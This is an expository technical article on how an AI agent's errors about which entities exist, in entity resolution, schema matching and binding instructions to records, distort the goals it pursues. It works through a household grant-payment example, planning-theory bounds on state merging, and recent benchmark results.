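# How an agent's errors about which things exist can change its goals

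## Why a goal depends on a list of things

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out instructions using tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Most instructions worth delegating concern things in the world, such as customers, accounts, households or files. The agent works from records, and each record is one description of a thing, such as a row in a database. Before it can follow the instruction, the agent has to decide which things the records describe. If it decides wrongly, it can follow a correctly worded instruction and still produce the wrong result, and there may be no sign of the error in its data.

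For example, a city office might hold six records, r1 to r6, that describe three households, and tell an agent to pay each household one grant of 500 dollars.

| Household | Records | Grant due |
|---|---|---|
| A | r1, r2 | $500 |
| B | r3 | $500 |
| C | r4, r5, r6 | $500 |

The right result is three grants totaling 1,500 dollars. But the letters A, B and C don't appear in the office's data. The agent has six rows, and the instruction doesn't help it work out which rows belong together.

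Some real programs have goals that depend on a list of things. Lifeline, a US discount on phone service for people with low incomes, allows one discount per household. The Federal Register's *Lifeline and Link Up Reform and Modernization* (2012) describes a national database that regulators created to stop several carriers from collecting support for the same subscriber. Lifeline Support's *What is a Household?* defines a household as people who live together and share money, so a married couple at one address gets one discount, while four roommates who share no expenses are four households. An agent that grouped records by address would count the couple correctly but treat the roommates as one household. The US census has a similar problem. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) explains that the census aims to count everyone exactly once but often counts students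 twice, at the university and at their parents' home.

### What an entity model contains

An entity model is the agent's account of which things exist in its domain. It covers the kinds of thing (household, person, payment), the attributes each kind has (an address, an income), the individual things (A, B and C), and the links from records to things (r1 and r2 both describe A). The kinds, their attributes and the relations between them make up an ontology, which *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) describes as a machine-readable account of what kinds of entities a body of data contains and how they relate. An agent can have a flawless ontology and still have a bad entity model, for example if it defines a household correctly but puts record r3 in the wrong one.

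For each record r, h(r) is the household it really describes, and g(r) is the household to which the agent has assigned it. The office wants to pay one grant for each distinct value of h, but the agent can only pay one for each distinct value of g. If g combines two real households, the agent has made a false merge, and one of them misses out on a grant. If g divides a household into several, the agent has made a false split, and that household is paid more than once. A household with no record is missing from both functions, so regrouping the records cannot recover it.

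Sometimes the agent can read g directly from the data. Binette and Steorts define a unique identifier as an attribute that matches across two records exactly when the records refer to the same entity. If every row had a reliable household number, the grant agent would only need to group rows by that number. Analysts often have no such number, because privacy rules keep it from them or because it never existed.

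Agents increasingly build the list themselves. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory system that extracts facts from conversations, assigns each mention of a person or company to a single persistent entry, and links the facts through those entries. *H-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that looks for an exact match to a new name and, if it finds none, uses shared words and fuzzy string matching. If the name is close enough to an existing entry, the system merges the two. *Automatic Ontology Construction Using LLMs as an External Layer of Memory* (Salovsky and Gorshkova, 2026) goes further and proposes that a language model should build the ontology from documents and dialogue and then plan with it. Its quantitative evidence is a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with an undisclosed number of runs, so the paper illustrates the design better than it supports it.

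Names are an unreliable basis for such a list. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov et al., 2026) uses two invented companies whose names share two of three words: Zephyron Cloud Solutions of Seattle, with revenue of $5.1 billion, and Zephyron Cloud Systems of Austin, with $18 million. An agent that merged their entries would record the smaller company's revenue under the larger company's account. Agents do make this kind of mistake, as well as the opposite one of entering the same thing twice. The error analysis in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) includes both duplicate entries and separate museum transactions that an agent had merged into one.

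### From fields to an action

The grant agent matches the fields, groups the records, binds the instruction to particular things, and then acts. The order matters because at each step it treats the previous result as settled. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) likewise describes grouping records as a step that builds on matching their fields.

Schema matching is finding which categories and fields in two data sources have the same meaning. *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching* (Rahm and Bernstein, 2001) gives an example with two customer tables. One has the fields C#, CName, FirstName and LastName, and the other has CustID, Company, Contact and Phone. C# matches CustID, CName matches Company, FirstName and LastName together match Contact, and Phone has no match. A newcomer could well match CName to Contact instead, since "CName" might be the name of the contact. Rahm and Bernstein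 say that software cannot in general find every match without human help, mainly because most schemas depend on meanings that nobody formally wrote down. People can supply those meanings, but slowly. *SCHEMORA* (Gungor, Paulsen and Kang, 2025) cites reports of 40 to 80 hours to map one dataset to a common medical standard. The time it takes is a large part of why anyone would give the job to a language model.

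Entity resolution means deciding which records describe the same real thing. Binette and Steorts reproduce public voter records from Durham County, North Carolina, in which two rows have the same name, age (31), sex, and codes for race and birthplace, but different registration numbers. One woman may have registered again after a move, or two women may happen to match on all of those fields. The rows alone do not show which is true, but anyone counting voters has to decide whether to count one woman or two.

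Entity binding means deciding which entity an instruction refers to before acting on it. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) use the request "email Alex about the launch", where an agent can correctly pick the email tool and still write to the wrong Alex. According to *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), binding must happen before a database query runs. A document search can return several near matches for the model to interpret, but a query needs one identifier, and if several customers fit the name, the agent cannot safely pick one at random. In the grant case, "each household" binds to every entry on the agent's list, so any errors in the list carry over into the payments.

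### Other ways to miss the same goal

The intended goal is what the person wants, applied to the households that really exist. The effective goal is what the agent actually pursues when it applies the stated goal to its entity model. Goal misspecification is a difference between the two, and in the cases discussed here it comes from errors in the entity model, not from the wording of the goal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, mostly use the term more narrowly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies it to a training objective that does not accurately capture what its designers wanted.

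A grant agent could also fail even with a perfect list of households. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three problems that can lead to accidental harm: a criterion that leaves out important consequences, a failure to learn the intended behavior, and unreliable performance in use. All three could occur at the city office, and each needs a different fix.

Suppose the office wrote "pay each applicant" but meant each household. An agent with a flawless entity model would still pay every applicant, because the error is in the instruction, and the office could fix it by changing the wording. New wording would not help an agent that mistakenly treats r2 and r3 as one household, because "household" is already the right word.

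The distinction is less clear than this suggests. An office that writes "household" without defining it has arguably worded the goal badly, as the Lifeline roommates show, and defining a household by shared money would improve the instruction. But someone would still have to apply that definition to six rows that may have no column for shared money. Better wording can help specify what kind of thing counts as a household, but it can't specify which records belong to which household without listing them.

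Goal misgeneralization is a different fault, and it comes from training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that received correct feedback in training and keeps its skills in a new setting, but pursues a goal nobody intended. In the paper's main example, an agent earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and during training a partner bot shows it the way. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles but followed the new partner, even as its losses grew. Nothing suggests that it mistook one sphere for another, so a better inventory of spheres would presumably not have helped. This suggests testing the grant agent by giving it the correct grouping and changing nothing else. If it then sends out three grants, one to each household, the entity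 model was at fault.

Without that test, the two faults can look alike. Shah and colleagues attribute goals by behavior, and an agent that pays from a wrong list behaves just like one whose goal is to pay everything on that list. Their definition also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which separates many of the cases. They provisionally take "capable" to mean that a little tuning would get the system to do the task well. If the six rows lack the information needed to tell A from B, no tuning will supply it, and the case is not goal misgeneralization. If the information is there but the agent groups the rows badly out of a habit from training, the two diagnoses overlap.

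Goal misgeneralization and a wrong list of things usually have different causes. Researchers try to predict misgeneralization from how the agent was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. A list of households can become wrong long after training, for example when a clerk tidies the spreadsheet that contains it.

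The remaining case is plain incompetence, where the agent chooses the right households but botches the payments. It might enter 50 instead of 500, or fail to retry after the payment tool times out. Shah and colleagues produced the equivalent by flipping the sphere agent's view upside down, after which it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal. An agent that better predicts the effects of its actions will make fewer mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, the same improvement makes it more effective at pursuing that goal. Similarly, if an agent has a faulty list and an unreliable payment tool, fixing only the tool means it sends all of the wrong grants instead of some of them.

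### An alignment question with database evidence

The subject combines an alignment question, whether an agent pursues what people meant, with database research that mostly predates such agents. Binette and Steorts date the recognition of entity resolution as a hard statistical problem to 1959. Alignment researchers have a closely related problem, ontology identification, which concerns how to carry a goal from one description of the world to another. Few tests have directly examined how AI agents handle wrong or easily confused entities, and those tests are recent.

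Suresh Babu and Indukuri ran five models on 60 office tasks. The agents chose the right tool every time, but under the four methods that required them to act, they acted on the wrong entity in 24 to 26 percent of runs. Some tasks had no single right target, and the researchers counted any action on those as an error. The figure therefore includes both bad choices and errors the agents could not avoid because they weren't allowed to ask. It still shows that an agent can choose the right tool and use it on the wrong target.

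Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, started from a widely used simulation of retail customer service. No two customers in its test tasks share both a name and a zip code, so agents could do well without having to tell such customers apart. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. When the lookup tool returned that other customer first, 13 agents changed the wrong account, or charged its payment method, in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one in five. When the tool returned the right customer first, no agent did either. The error rates therefore apply only when two customers match and the tool returns the wrong one first, and they don't measure how often real shops have such customers.

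Ahuja and colleagues tested memory and scored answers rather than actions. Only 15 of their 310 questions concern entity resolution, and none of the eight systems they compared with their own got more than six of those right. With 15 questions, one lucky answer changes a score by almost seven percentage points. Orzechowski and colleagues studied how well an ontology works as a check on agents' answers.

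None of these experiments has an agent build a list and then apply a goal to every entry, as the grant agent must. The best measurements of list quality come from data integration. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 configure a pipeline, from matching fields to merging records, and compared it with pipelines that graduate students had set up by hand. Scores of that kind give the rate of errors in the list, and the effect on a goal has to be worked out from that rate.

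## How a wrong list changes what a fixed goal asks for

An agent can apply its goal only to its entity model, because the model is all it has to work with. Let w be a state of the world, and let f be the function that turns w into the agent's list of things and their attributes. The goal, U, is a score that takes such a list as its input. What the agent pursues is then:

effective goal = U(f(w))

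The office wants U(f\*(w)), where f\* lists the households that really exist and what each has received. In the earlier notation, f groups the records by g and f\* groups them by h. Both formulas use the same U, but if f and f\* differ, the agent and the office can rank outcomes differently even though they agree on every word of the instruction.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the same construction for an agent that replaces its old model of the world with a new one. The agent's goal, U, scores states of the old model, so de Blanc looks for a function φ from new states to old ones and scores the new states with U∘φ, which applies φ and then U. De Blanc's φ is meant to be designed with care, whereas the grant agent's f is a by-product of matching fields and grouping rows, and nobody at the office may ever have looked at it.

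### The grant errors worked through

Suppose the agent sends each grant to the first record in a group, and U counts the entries that have received exactly 500 dollars. The table shows what happens with the correct list, with each of two errors, and with both errors.

| List | Groups | Grants go to | Total | Right on the agent's list | Right in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | r1 r2 / r3 / r4 r5 r6 | A, B, C | $1,500 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
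| A merged with B | r1 r2 r3 / r4 r5 r6 | A, C | $1,000 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| r6 split from C | r1 r2 / r3 / r4 r5 / r6 | A, B, C, C | $2,000 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Both errors | r1 r2 r3 / r4 r5 / r6 | A, C, C | $1,500 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

When the agent merges A with B, it pays two grants and B gets nothing. B misses out instead of A only because r1 comes before r3 in the spreadsheet. The sort order therefore determines who goes without a grant, which is a welfare policy choice that nobody knew they were making.

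When the agent splits r6 from C, it pays four grants and C gets two of them. An office that expects three grants would notice either mistake by itself from the total. When the agent makes both mistakes, the merge removes one payment and the split adds one, so the agent pays the expected three grants, totaling 1,500 dollars. Only A gets the right amount, while B gets nothing and C gets 1,000 dollars.

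In every row, the agent gives its own result a perfect score. It would also give the correct result a lower score. Suppose a clerk had already made the correct payments by hand, to r1, r3 and r4. An agent with both errors would count these as 1,000 dollars for its first entry, 500 for its second and nothing for its third, and would score them one out of three. If its instructions also covered fixing discrepancies, it would try to take 500 dollars back from A or B and send another 500 to C. An agent that had the right list but was bad at carrying out the task might fail to reach the correct outcome, but it wouldn't undo that outcome if it were already in place.

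### Different goals, different damage

Whether an error in the list matters, and in which direction, depends on the form of the goal. The next table covers six common forms. A missing entity is a household with no entry. In every row but the last, "wrong kind" means that a shop is listed as a household. The cells follow from the definitions and are not measurements of agents.

| Goal | False merge | False split | Missing entity | Wrong kind |
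|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the households | Too low | Too high | Too low | Too high |
| Sum their incomes, one figure per entry | Too low if one figure is dropped | Too high if both entries carry the same figure | Too low | Includes the shop's income |
| Pay one grant per household | One household gets nothing | One household gets two | It gets nothing | The shop gets a grant |
| Allow each household at most $500 | Two households share one limit | One household can get $1,000 | No limit covers it | A limit falls on the shop |
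| Find the largest household | A combined entry can win | The true winner can lose | It can't win | The shop can win |
| Leave household X untouched | A neighbor gains protection, or X loses it under the neighbor's name | Some of X's records lose protection | Nothing marks X as protected | An agent looking for X among households won't find it |

Errors in the list affect sums least, provided that the amounts belong to the records and not to the entries. The office's total spending for the year is the same however the agent groups the records. But total income can be wrong if the agent keeps only one income per household, because it has to drop a figure when it merges two households and may count one twice when it splits a household.

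Errors in an agent's list often don't affect a search for the best or largest item, but sometimes they make the result badly wrong. An agent looking for the largest of three households, with five, four and three members, should pick the household of five. If it mistakenly merges the two smaller households, it will pick the combined household of seven. If it instead splits the largest into three and two, it will pick the household of four. In a city of thousands, merging two couples would not change the result, because a household of four would still be smaller than the largest. A single average error rate would therefore be a poor guide to how often such a search fails.

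The Lifeline phone discount is limited to one per household. If an agent instead pays a grant to every household, a false split makes it send extra money unprompted. Under a limit, a household gets the extra benefit only if it applies again, perhaps with a differently spelled name, so families with a reason to apply twice will be overrepresented among the false splits. A false merge under a limit turns away honest applicants, such as someone whose roommate has already used the allowance for their address.

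Errors about protection also differ in how much harm they do. If the agent extends X's protection to a neighbor, someone may have to do a little extra work by hand. But if X has a second entry without the protection, the agent can delete or overwrite exactly what the office told it to leave alone. The same list can therefore be good enough for one instruction and dangerous for another, and a score for how well the agent matched its records won't show which instructions are safe.

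### How much a merge can cost

Research on planning has a theorem about a related loss in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choices. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. State abstraction means merging some states into groups and planning over the groups.

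An agent can merge some states without losing the best plan. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize 2006 results by Li, Walsh and Littman on five rules for exact merging. Four of the rules merge states that have the same rewards and transitions, the same Q-values under every policy, the same optimal Q-values, or the same best action with the same value. Under any of these four, the best plan over the groups is also best in the original problem. The fifth rule merges states whenever the same action is best, even if the payoffs differ, and planning after such a merge can produce a worse plan. This happens in the paper's small grid world, where the rule discards everything except the agent's horizontal position. Similarly, in the grants example, the best action for households A and B is the same, a 500-dollar payment, but that alone doesn't make it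 safe to treat them as one household.

Real cases are seldom exactly alike, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, asked what happens when an agent merges states that are only nearly the same. Let ε be the largest difference the agent tolerates, for any action, between the optimal Q-values of two states in the same group. They prove that

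value lost ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. Averaging within a group misstates Q-values by up to ε at each step, and over the discounted future these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate a poor action by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent may make such a choice at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

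With γ = 0.95, the value Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02/0.0025 = 8, or 40 percent of that maximum. If ε is 0.025 or more, the formula gives at least 20, so it no longer rules out losing everything. The result assumes that every pair of merged states meets the ε condition for every action, and that the agent finds the best plan in the merged model. It also assumes that the merged model's rewards and transitions are weighted averages of the true ones.

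The condition is strict because it depends on the worst pair of states, not a typical one. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) bases a similar bound on the largest gap in Q-values within any group, so one bad merge among thousands of good ones determines the overall guarantee.

Abel and colleagues also ran the method on five small simulated tasks. In one, an agent on a grid ten rows high and four columns wide gets its reward at the top, so moving up is always best. Merging each row into a single state cuts 40 states to 10 without making the agent perform any worse. In a taxi task, where the agent must deliver passengers, results stayed level until ε reached roughly 0.02 to 0.025, then fell sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that once the merged states hide something the agent needs to finish the task, it can't earn any reward. In a randomly generated task with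 many nearly optimal plans, results declined gradually.

The grant example works like the taxi example. Suppose the office gives one point for each household that gets its first grant, and the agent that merges A and B tracks only whether each entry has been paid. It then can't distinguish the state where only A has been paid from the state where both have. Paying r3 earns one more point in the first state than in the second, so ε is at least 1, which is 40 times the level at which the bound becomes vacuous. Treating r4, r5 and r6 as one household is also a merge, but its ε is zero because the goal doesn't depend on which of C's records was paid.

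An agent can't judge the damage from how well its plan scores in its own model. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) prove that the value computed in an averaged model can be higher or lower than the true value. In their example, an action leads to a certain outcome with probability 0.1 from one state and never from another. Merging the two states gives 0.05, which is wrong for both. They also describe two methods that give upper and lower bounds on the true value. One keeps the whole range from 0 to 0.1, and the other lets an imaginary opponent choose which of the original states the agent is in. Both methods need the original states, so a grant agent that has never considered B as a separate household can't use either one.

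*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that learn while they act. The paper bounds how much value an agent can lose in one episode when it treats each group of states as a single state, and shows that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. If a learning method that tries out promising options runs unchanged on the groups, the error from merging states adds to the agent's loss, and the agent doesn't know how large that error is.

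These theorems are too optimistic for the grant case. They describe agents that lose information but still receive the true rewards, averaged over each group. The grant agent instead computes its reward from its own list, so it gives itself full reward for the wrong payments. The theorems are also of little use for understanding false splits. In planning theory, keeping states apart unnecessarily only wastes effort, as long as the rewards are right. But C gets two grants because the split changes what the agent counts as a success.

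### False belief or wrong goal

A skeptic could accept all of this and say that the goal never changed. On this view, the agent's goal is to pay each household, and it falsely believes that r3 belongs to household A. People have false beliefs all the time, and evidence corrects them. Household B will complain, the agent will revise its list, and B will get its grant.

Sometimes that is right. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent probability that r3 is a separate household, and regards a missed grant and a double payment as equally bad. It will pay r3 only if the probability is above 50 percent, so it doesn't pay at first. Then B complains. If such a complaint is nine times as likely when B really is separate, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent, and the agent pays. This agent had a false belief, and describing it as having the wrong goal would add nothing.

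If the 20 percent were zero, the complaint would have no effect, because nine times zero is zero. The agent would explain the complaint some other way, such as by a lost payment or an attempt to claim twice. The essay *ontology identification* gives an extreme example, a program whose task is to make as much diamond as possible and which can only consider universes built from indivisible atoms. When the program sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is a world of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics.

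Now suppose the agent can doubt its list but still scores success by it, earning a point for each entry that has exactly one grant. After the complaint, it may well put the probability that B is a separate household at 69 percent. It still won't pay B, because it would then lose a point for putting a second grant on an entry that already has one. The skeptic is wrong in this case, because the evidence corrected the agent's belief without changing its behavior.

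It can be impossible to tell from an agent's behavior whether it rules B out or gives B no weight. *Ontology identification* makes this point about its diamond program, which would act the same whether it gave zero probability to every universe made of quarks or gave all such universes the same score. An agent compares actions by multiplying the probability of each possible world by the score of the outcome there, then adding the results. Worlds with zero probability drop out of the sum, and worlds where every action scores the same can't favor one action over another. Whether the fault is in the agent's beliefs or its goal still matters to whoever has to repair it. Showing the agent B's lease can help if the list is an uncertain belief, but if the agent scores itself by the list, someone has to change the scoring.

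The skeptic's argument works only if the goal refers to households outside the model and the agent's observations could expose the error. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the best case for such an agent. In the paper's example, an agent scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable, r, which it has to infer from its observations. It can also overwrite those observations, much as a person might tape a picture over a security camera. Hibbard proves that it won't. An agent of this type has a reason to keep observing the world, because if it overwrote its observations, it would estimate r less accurately and expect fewer points.

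The proof covers less than the skeptic needs. Hibbard points out that the score refers to a variable in the agent's learned model, not to r itself. More observation improves the agent's estimate of a variable the model already contains. The grant agent would get a better estimate of whether the combined entry for A and B has been paid, but it may never consider whether that entry is one household or two. Hibbard does expect such agents to keep revising their models, which could separate A from B. He also warns that a description in the goal may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing. An agent also has a reason to keep observing only if it is uncertain. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. An agent that is wrongly certain will see just as little reason to check.

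Ordinary evidence may not show which of the two lists is right. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could pursue what people actually care about, notes that we usually judge a model's accuracy by how well it predicts what we sense. A list that merges A and B can fit the same six rows as well as a list that keeps them apart. To choose between them, the agent needs something that isn't in the rows, such as a visit, a lease, or a complaint from B. The essay also notes that people want their goals met in fact, not just in their own estimation, but that some things they care about may not exist, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. The office has a similar difficulty even though households do exist, because if two of four roommates share some expenses and not others, there may be no fact about how many households they form. The office then has to decide what it wants before anyone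 can say that the agent's belief is false.

The skeptic's argument also works better for some errors than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls it an ontic shift when an agent comes to believe that one particular thing exists, and an ontological shift when it gains or drops a whole class of things. Learning that B exists is an ontic shift, and an agent that means to pay every household can include B at once. If the agent instead learns that its "households" were postal addresses all along, its belief is now correct, but it still has to work out what "each household" means in a world of addresses, people and shared budgets, and it can't learn that from a complaint by B.

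Today's agents probably mix these cases. A language model that reads B's complaint can consider that two records might describe two families. But a payment script that the same model wrote earlier may run through the groups and stop when each has a payment, without taking the complaint into account. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, the errors depended on which customer the lookup tool returned first, which fits a false belief better than a goal tied to the wrong customer. Some of those errors were charges, though, which go through even if the agent would have changed its mind later.

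## Errors in matching categories and fields

The grant office's six records came from one spreadsheet. Larger organizations keep data about the same customers in several systems, and an agent that works across them has to decide which categories and fields correspond before it can compare any records. If it misreads a field, the error affects every record that has that field, not just two households as in a mistaken merge.

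### Scoring and selecting matches

A schema matcher is a program that takes two schemas (lists of tables and their fields) and gives each pair of fields a similarity score, usually from 0 to 1. Rahm and Bernstein describe four kinds of evidence it can use. It can compare names, using spelling rules and lists of synonyms. It can compare data types, since a date is unlikely to match a price. It can compare values, which may all resemble phone numbers or fall in the same range. It can also compare structure, such as which table a field belongs to and how that table links to others.

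Suppose a company has a billing system with the fields State, Opened and Fee, and a sales system with the fields Status, State and Since. In the billing system, State records whether an account is active or inactive. In the sales system, Status has that role, and State is a US state in a separate table of addresses. A matcher might score the billing system's State like this:

| Billing "State" against | Name | Type | Values | Structure | Average |
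|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales "Status" | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Sales "State" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

State and Status have a name score of 1 − 2/6, because changing one into the other takes two one-letter edits and the longer name has six letters. A matcher that used only names would pair the two fields called State. The fields' values rule out that match, but only two of the seven prototypes that Rahm and Bernstein compared in 2001 used values.

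After scoring every pair the same way, the matcher has a similarity matrix, with billing fields in the rows and sales fields in the columns:

| | Status | State | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| **Opened** | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| **Fee** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the matcher takes the highest passing score in each row. It pairs State with Status and Opened with Since, and leaves Fee unmatched. If it takes the highest passing score in each column instead, it also pairs the sales system's State with the billing system's State, at 0.55. If it accepts only pairs in which each field is the other's best match, it drops that extra pair and keeps the two good ones.

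The best match in the matrix can still be wrong for the agent's task. Suppose the billing system marks an account inactive after 60 days without a payment, and the sales system does so after a year without a sales call. A manager tells an agent to cut spending on inactive accounts. If the agent treats the two fields as one, it will cut spending on customers who pay every month but haven't had a sales call in a year. None of the four kinds of evidence includes the definition of "inactive". A check that rejects field names missing from the schema wouldn't catch the error either, because both fields exist.

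Whether two fields match can also depend on the goal. Rahm and Bernstein note that Salary and Income may be the same thing in a payroll application but not in a tax application, so they would reuse old matches only for related work. The rules for when fields match are often unwritten, so in *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models*, Buss, Safari and colleagues (2025) expect users to verify a model's matches. However, people who check matches also have biases.

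### Kinds of error and the goals they redirect

A matcher can miss a true match, accept a false one, match only one field when several are needed, or choose a category that is too broad or too narrow. It can also match two fields that share a label but differ in meaning or unit. The goals in this table are invented, but some of the errors are real.

| Error | Example | Goal | What the agent does |
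|---|---|---|---|
| Missed match | "closes" and "endDate" both give a show's last day | Stop advertising shows that have ended | Keeps advertising shows whose last day is under "closes" |
| False match | A list of all airports matched with the airports where certain flights land | Notify every airport where our flights land | Notifies every airport on the list |
| Wrong cardinality | Price matched with Cost, which also includes tax | Reject orders that cost over $100 | Accepts a $95 order that costs $104.50 with 10% tax |
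| Wrong level of generality | "created" and "updated" both treated as "timestamp" | Delete files nobody has updated since 2020 | Deletes a file created in 2015 and edited yesterday |
| Same label, different meaning | "inactive" in billing and in sales | Cut spending on inactive accounts | Cuts off paying customers |
| Same label, different unit | Monthly income read as yearly income | Pay households with incomes under $20,000 a year | Pays a household that earns $4,000 a month |

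Korini (2026), in *SINT-Flow*, reports that GPT-5.2 made the errors with the show dates and the airports. The model rejected the date match because one column contained phrases such as "Open Run" and the other contained calendar dates. In the airport case, both columns held airport codes, so the values looked alike.

Matches differ in cardinality, the number of fields on each side. For the price example, Rahm and Bernstein give the correct match as Cost = Price × (1 + Tax/100), which computes one field from two others. A matcher that pairs each field with its single best partner will never find this match. Rahm and Bernstein wrote in 2001 that existing methods hardly dealt with such cases.

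Some systems deliberately match fields at a more general level. *LLMATCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a language model group related fields, such as created_at and updated_at, under one broader name. The system matches the broad names, then chooses among the original fields. This makes a large schema easier to handle, but it's safe only if the system completes the second step. Matchers that use lists of word meanings can generalize too far by accident. For example, they may match "book" with "article" because both are publications.

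A matcher's precision is the share of its claimed matches that are right, and its recall is the share of true matches that it finds. Lowering the threshold for accepting a match usually raises recall and lowers precision. Buss and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both put recall first. Buss and colleagues do so because it takes a person less effort to reject a wrong candidate than to find a right one that is missing. This reasoning assumes that a person will check the list. If an agent acts on the matches directly, nobody rejects the false ones, so a matcher tuned for human review could be a poor choice for it.

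### How language models match fields

A language model has knowledge that a list of synonyms lacks, such as what a hospital ward is or how an invoice works. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, survey methods that prompt a model directly, retrieve relevant material first, draw on a graph of known facts, or let an agent plan the matching. They add that few agent-run systems for preparing data have been fully studied.

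Gungor and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 matched database fields more accurately when their system narrowed the candidates first than when the prompt contained the whole target schema. They matched MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to a medical standard called OMOP. The model's first answer was right for 54 percent of fields with narrowed candidates, compared with 24 percent with the whole schema.

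To match fields between two schemas, most current systems first retrieve candidates. They turn each field's name and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and keep the nearest fields from the other schema. A language model then reranks this shortlist. Gungor and colleagues also have the model write alternative names for fields, so that a search for locations can find "ward_id" under the name "location id".

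Li and Zhang (2026), in *Correspondences as Decisions*, rerank candidate matches by judging each one separately. Their example is a cancer dataset with a field called figo_grade, which could match either tumor_grade or figo_stage. Grade describes how abnormal the tumor cells look and stage describes how far the cancer has spread, so an agent recruiting "stage 3" patients for a trial would recruit the wrong people if it confused them. For each candidate, the system asks whether it matches and gets a probability. These probabilities don't have to add up to one, so several candidates can match, or none. The system combines each probability with a score for names and values, which counts only if each field scores well as a match for the other. A model compares the candidates side by side only if the two kinds of evidence favor different candidates and the top combined scores are close. This happened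 for 5.7 percent of fields, and comparing candidates side by side every time made the results worse.

When a language model does the matching, the order of the columns in the prompt can also change the answer. Buss and colleagues therefore ask several times, with the columns shuffled, different sample values, and the two tables swapped. They then merge the answers from the two directions. Averaging the confidence scores weakens a match that appears in only one direction, and multiplying them removes it. They also try stable matching, which picks pairs so that no two fields both score higher with each other than with their assigned matches. In their tests, written descriptions of the fields helped most. That fits the billing example, where a sentence defining "inactive" would have helped more than adding sample values.

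### Current accuracy

*No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. Its matching pipeline ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, and used the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 to settle disputed fields. F1 in the table is a single score that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

| Work | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
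| Gungor and colleagues, 2025 | MIMIC-III to OMOP | First answer right 54%, right answer in top five 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Four pairs of single tables | F1 of 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Seven pairs of multi-table schemas | F1 of 0.30 to 0.85 |
| Li and Zhang, October 2026 | 561 cases from six groups of benchmarks | First answer right 91% |
| Kirlik and colleagues, November 2026 | 3,162 fields in 41 tasks | First answer right 76% by default, 91.5% at best |

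These figures come from different data and rules, so small gaps between them mean little. Li and Zhang's result did not differ significantly from that of Magneto, an earlier system they tested on the same cases, but their system took about 16 seconds per case instead of 123. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model. The gap they found between single tables and whole schemas probably still matters, because real systems tend to have many tables.

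Matching is harder when there are many tables, as results on MIMIC-III show. *ConStruM* (2026) includes a reconstruction of Matchmaker, an earlier language-model system, that scored 61.3 percent with GPT-4.1, close to the published result. Kirlik and colleagues' default pipeline scored 66 percent. OMOP repeats the same identifiers in many tables, and the systems often pick the right name in the wrong table. Gungor and colleagues list ten cases in which their system's answer was close but wrong. In nine of them, it chose the right patient or visit identifier from the wrong table. In the tenth, it matched the time of a transfer to the end of a stay instead of the start.

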